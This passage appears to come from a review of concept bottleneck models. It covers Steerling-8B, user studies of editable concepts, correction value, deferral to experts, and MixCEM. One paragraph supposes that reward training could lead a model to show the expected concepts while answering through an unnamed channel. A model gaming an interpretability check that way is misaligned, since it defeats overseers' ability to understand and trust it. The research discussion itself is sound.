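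A more basic objection, from a forum comment on the *Steerling-8B* release, is that training a model on concept labels could make it look interpretable even if those concepts don't cause its decisions. The strongest version of this objection is wrong, because the named concepts do enter the calculation of every score. The worry is still fair, because the two side channels could decide the answer.

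### What one 8B model can show about larger ones

Steerling-8B shows that a company can automatically label more than a trillion tokens, train a language model with tens of thousands of named concepts, and get a usable result. Before this, it was reasonable to doubt that the approach would work outside small classifiers. The result is much weaker evidence about the most capable models. Guide Labs completed one training run at this size, and late entanglement appeared in that run despite promising small trials. Larger models may have further problems that don't appear at 8B.

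The tasks may also become harder to describe with a list of concepts. Most concepts on the current list are topics, such as a branch of mathematics or a kind of missing pet. A topic can explain why a model favours certain words, but not how it solved an equation or came to deceive someone. Steerling-8B solves only 8–10% of the problems on the harder of its two mathematics benchmarks, so it offers little chance to test whether named concepts can describe difficult reasoning.

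Its training also ends with imitating example answers. Developers of more capable models usually add reinforcement learning, which rewards successful results and can change how a model works internally. Guide Labs suggests using rewards to control which concepts a model uses, but has not tested this. Such rewards could also lead the model to keep the right concepts active while relying on the unnamed part to produce its answers.

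Even if the named concepts accounted for every output score, they would describe only the last step of the model's computation, as in the image classifiers. The paper notes this limit, saying that inherent interpretability does not mean complete transparency.

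## Whether people decide better when they can see and correct the concepts

A model with named concepts is supposed to help people make decisions, such as a doctor grading an X-ray. Most of the evidence for this comes from simulations in which a program corrects the concepts. Few researchers have given such a model to people and counted how often those people decide correctly.

### The largest study with real users

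Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, ran two online experiments with 705 participants. In one, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 people decided which of two species of sparrow a photograph showed. Each person classified ten items, of which the model got eight right. One group had no help, a second saw only the model's answer, a third also saw which of six concepts the model had detected, and a fourth could switch those concepts on or off and see the answer update. Participants did not learn during the experiment whether their decisions were correct.

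| Support | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

People who could edit the concepts did slightly better than the model, which scored 80%, and clearly better than people without help. But they did not do significantly better than people who saw only the model's answer. Concepts did help people resist the model's mistakes about emails. When the model was wrong about an email, people who could see but not edit the concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the answer.

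About a third of the people who could edit the concepts never did. Excluding these people raises the final sparrow score to 86%, which is barely significantly higher than the 79% for the answer alone (p = 0.049). The researchers conclude that people have to use the editing feature to benefit from it. But those who chose to use it may have been more careful to begin with. The researchers reply that more careful people should also have done better on emails, and the people who edited did not. That is a fair point, but care may help more on an unfamiliar task with clearly visible features.

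People changed wrongly detected concepts more often than correct ones, but they left most of the errors unchanged. In the sparrow experiment they changed 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the correct ones. For emails, where a concept such as "time pressure" is partly a matter of opinion, the figures were 22% and 9%.

The conditions were favourable in some ways, because there were only two possible answers and six concepts, and the researchers picked bird photographs that showed all six. They excluded 38% of the participants in the sparrow experiment, mostly for failing attention checks, and most of those who failed were in the group without help. The people who remained in that group were probably unusually attentive, so the study may understate how much the model helped.

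In an earlier study, *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) asked 12 doctors with expertise in dermatology to diagnose ten skin images each, using a model with 22 clinical concepts. Seven doctors made 93 edits to the concepts. The edits generally left the concepts at least as accurate as before, but only 14 changed the model's diagnosis, and its diagnoses mostly did not improve. The researchers suggest that the model weighted the concepts differently than the doctors did. Doctors who edited concepts were right 78.6% of the time and the others 78.0%, a negligible difference in such a small group.

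The same researchers had 104 people, mostly university staff and students, play blackjack with a model's advice. Seeing the concepts improved their choice of moves. With the more accurate of two models, people who saw the concepts chose correctly 91.0% of the time, compared with 84.6% for those who saw only the advice. Letting people edit the concepts did not significantly improve their choices further. Each group had only 13 people, and Bogani and colleagues point out that players had to edit yes-or-no concepts with a sliding scale, which may have confused them.

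### Measuring what a correction is worth

These results are much weaker than those Koh and colleagues got by simulation, where the corrections came from the dataset and so were never wrong.

Skirzyński and colleagues measure the benefit of corrections in a way that also allows for mistaken ones. If t(g(x)) stands for the detected concepts g(x) after someone has changed some of them, the benefit is the expected accuracy after correction minus the accuracy before:

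Δ = P[f(t(g(x))) = y] − P[f(g(x)) = y].

A positive Δ may not justify using the model, because an ordinary network might be more accurate even after the model is corrected. The researchers therefore also calculate the gain, which is the model's accuracy after correction minus the ordinary network's accuracy.

They compared three sources of corrections on their robot classification task: one that was always right, a simulated expert that was right about every concept 80% of the time, and a language model that looked at the picture. The table gives the accuracy of a standard concept bottleneck model whose concepts came from the true rule. Before correction, it got 84.5% right, and an ordinary network got 88%.

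| Source of corrections | Up to one concept | Up to three | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 91.8% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| Right 80% of the time | 88.6% | 86.6% | 86.0% |
| Language model | 83.9% | 83.5% | 83.6% |

With perfect corrections to every concept, Δ is 7.5 points and the gain is 4. With an expert who is right 80% of the time, Δ is 1.5 points and the gain is −2, so an ordinary network would have been the better choice. This expert helped most when correcting a single concept, probably because the procedure starts with the concepts that matter most to an uncertain answer. One of these was often whether the robot had knees, which the model could only guess, so the expert was a clear improvement. But if the model detects another concept correctly 95% of the time, replacing its estimates with the expert's would raise the error rate on that concept from 5% to 20%.

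The language model was also right about 80% of the time overall, but its corrections made this model slightly worse. Its errors were concentrated on the knees, where it too was guessing. When the researchers swapped its answers about knees with the simulated expert's, the benefits switched too. An expert's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how useful its corrections will be, because the expert has to be good at the concepts the model gets wrong.

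Corrections can also save work when a person doesn't have to check every case. In a second benchmark, a model checks completed Sudoku boards using 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block. It must be 99% accurate on the boards it decides, and it passes the rest to a person. The work saved is the share of boards it decides minus the average share of concepts that the person checks. On blurry images, a standard concept bottleneck model saved 58.8% of the work without help and 66.6% when a person checked up to three concepts on each doubtful board. Checking all 27 saved no more, because the extra checking cancelled out the gain from deciding more boards. An ordinary network saved only 4.3%, so dividing the task into concepts saved much more work than the corrections did. The advantage of using concepts may be specific to tasks like this one, where a valid answer must meet many separate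 conditions.

### Models that learn when to ask

If experts make mistakes, a model should ask them only when they are likely to do better than it would. Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025), in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, train a model to make this choice for each concept and for the final answer. A wrong prediction by the model costs 1. Handing the question to a person costs λ, a number the designer chooses, plus 1 if the person is wrong. The model should therefore defer when

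P(model wrong) > P(person wrong) + λ.

Suppose λ is 0.1 and the model has a 30% chance of being wrong about a bird's beak. It should defer to a person who is wrong 10% of the time, since 0.1 plus λ is 0.2, which is less than 0.3. It should not defer to one who is wrong 25% of the time, since that sum is 0.35. Training can't minimise this objective directly, so the researchers use a smoother loss and prove that, under certain conditions, minimising it also minimises the objective. The model learns the person's strengths from examples that include both the true values and the person's answers.

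For one bird photograph, the model prompted a person to judge five of the 112 concepts. Grass partly covered the bird's underparts, and its back was hardly visible. The person's answers changed the model's prediction from the wrong species to the right one, even though people in this test could be wrong about concepts. Judging five concepts is a much more realistic demand on an expert than checking all 112.

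Over the whole bird dataset, however, deferring concepts did not change how accurately the system identified species. The researchers had simulated the human answers from the uncertainty that the original annotators recorded, and these answers were not accurate enough to help. When the penalty for deferring was low, the system identified almost every species correctly, but only because it passed nearly all the final decisions to a simulated person who always knew the species.

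Deferring the final answer was more useful when the concept list was incomplete. On a set of everyday images, the concepts could not distinguish a deer from a cat. With no penalty for deferring, the system was right 98.4% of the time while still deciding about 82% of the images itself. With a high penalty, its accuracy fell to 82.9%. The test used people's real answers about what each image showed, but the researchers assumed that they never made a mistake about a concept. The method also needs a record of each expert's past answers, which few hospitals would have for individual concepts.

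### Corrections on unfamiliar images

Correcting the concepts may not help if an image is unlike those in training, even when the expert is always right. This is a serious weakness because a radiologist might recognise something in a blurred or noisy X-ray that the model misses. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues traced the problem to the extra information that many newer designs let through, and named it leakage poisoning.

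A standard concept bottleneck model is largely unaffected by noise in the photograph once an expert has corrected its concepts. Marking "grey wings" as present replaces the model's estimate with 1, whatever the photograph looks like. If the expert corrects every concept, f receives the same values for a noisy photograph as for a clear one. In a concept embedding model, the correction selects the vector for "present", which still depends on the photograph. Noise distorts that vector, which may then be unlike anything f received in training. Side channels cause the same problem because corrections leave them unchanged.

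The researchers' solution, MixCEM, builds the vector for each concept from two parts:

c⁺ = c̄⁺ + (1 − H(p))·r⁺(x).

The first part, c̄⁺, is the same for every image, and the second, r⁺(x), carries the extra information from this image. The vector for "absent" has the same form. H(p) measures how uncertain the model is about the concept, from 0 when p is 0 or 1 to 1 when p is 0.5. If the model gives grey wings a probability of 0.99, about 92% of the extra information gets through, and if it gives 0.5, none does. Noisy images tend to make the model less certain, which reduces the second part, where noise can do damage. Training also drops the second part at random and rewards the model for predicting the right answer from the true concepts and the fixed vectors alone.

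On clear bird photographs with an incomplete concept list, MixCEM and a concept embedding model were equally accurate, at about 74%. MixCEM was more accurate when the researchers added random black and white pixels to the test images and then corrected the concepts. On animal photographs with only a tenth of the usual concepts, it outperformed the concept embedding model by up to about 48%. Blurring the images or altering them in other ways gave similar results.

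MixCEM did not always regain its full accuracy on such images. Without corrections, noise in 5% of the pixels still reduced its accuracy on the birds to 29.7%, compared with 24.1% for the concept embedding model. The method also depends on the model being uncertain about unfamiliar images. If it is confident and wrong, the distorted information still gets through. And an expert can't correct a concept if the image is too poor for them to recognise it.

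### Whether concepts raise trust more than accuracy

People may also trust a model more because it names its reasons, whether or not the reasons help them. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, tested this with 116 clinicians. Their system looked for established signs of melanoma and diagnosed it if it found at least two. The clinicians could see these signs but not correct them. Their accuracy was 66.2% without help, 72.3% with the system's diagnosis and 73.2% when they also saw the signs. The last increase was not statistically significant, but seeing the signs raised their trust in the system by 17.5% and their confidence in their own diagnoses by 12.3%. They also agreed with 67.9% of the system's wrong diagnoses when they saw the signs, up from 63%, though this difference could be due to chance.

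*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, had a better result. The accuracy of 76 dermatologists rose significantly, from 79.9% without explanations to 82.7% with them. The new system was more accurate than the earlier one and showed only the explanation it was most confident about, instead of all of them. Participants also no longer had to rate their trust and confidence each time. But everyone diagnosed the same images first without explanations and then with them, so part of the improvement may come from seeing the images twice.

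Bogani and colleagues found that overall trust was about the same whether people saw the concepts or only the answer. Those who had edited concepts were less inclined to agree that the model could outperform a novice, perhaps because they had noticed its mistakes. So although concepts increased trust without improving decisions in the first melanoma study, they don't always increase trust.

One reply to the worry about misplaced trust is that people can learn to use explanations more critically. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites experiments in which people relied less on an AI system's mistakes when they had to engage with its explanation before deciding, and evidence that explanations help more when they show where the system might fail. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) recommends making users consider why the advice might be wrong. It describes an experiment in which people coped best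 with an AI system's errors under the conditions they liked and trusted least, so effective safeguards may be unpopular.

Instructions alone are probably not enough to get people to correct concepts. Bogani and colleagues gave participants instructions, two practice trials and the chance of a cash bonus for accuracy, but a third of those who could edit the concepts never did. Requiring people to check a concept before they see the model's answer might work better, but neither they nor Furby and colleagues tried it. A model that defers could keep the checking manageable by selecting a few concepts for people to check.
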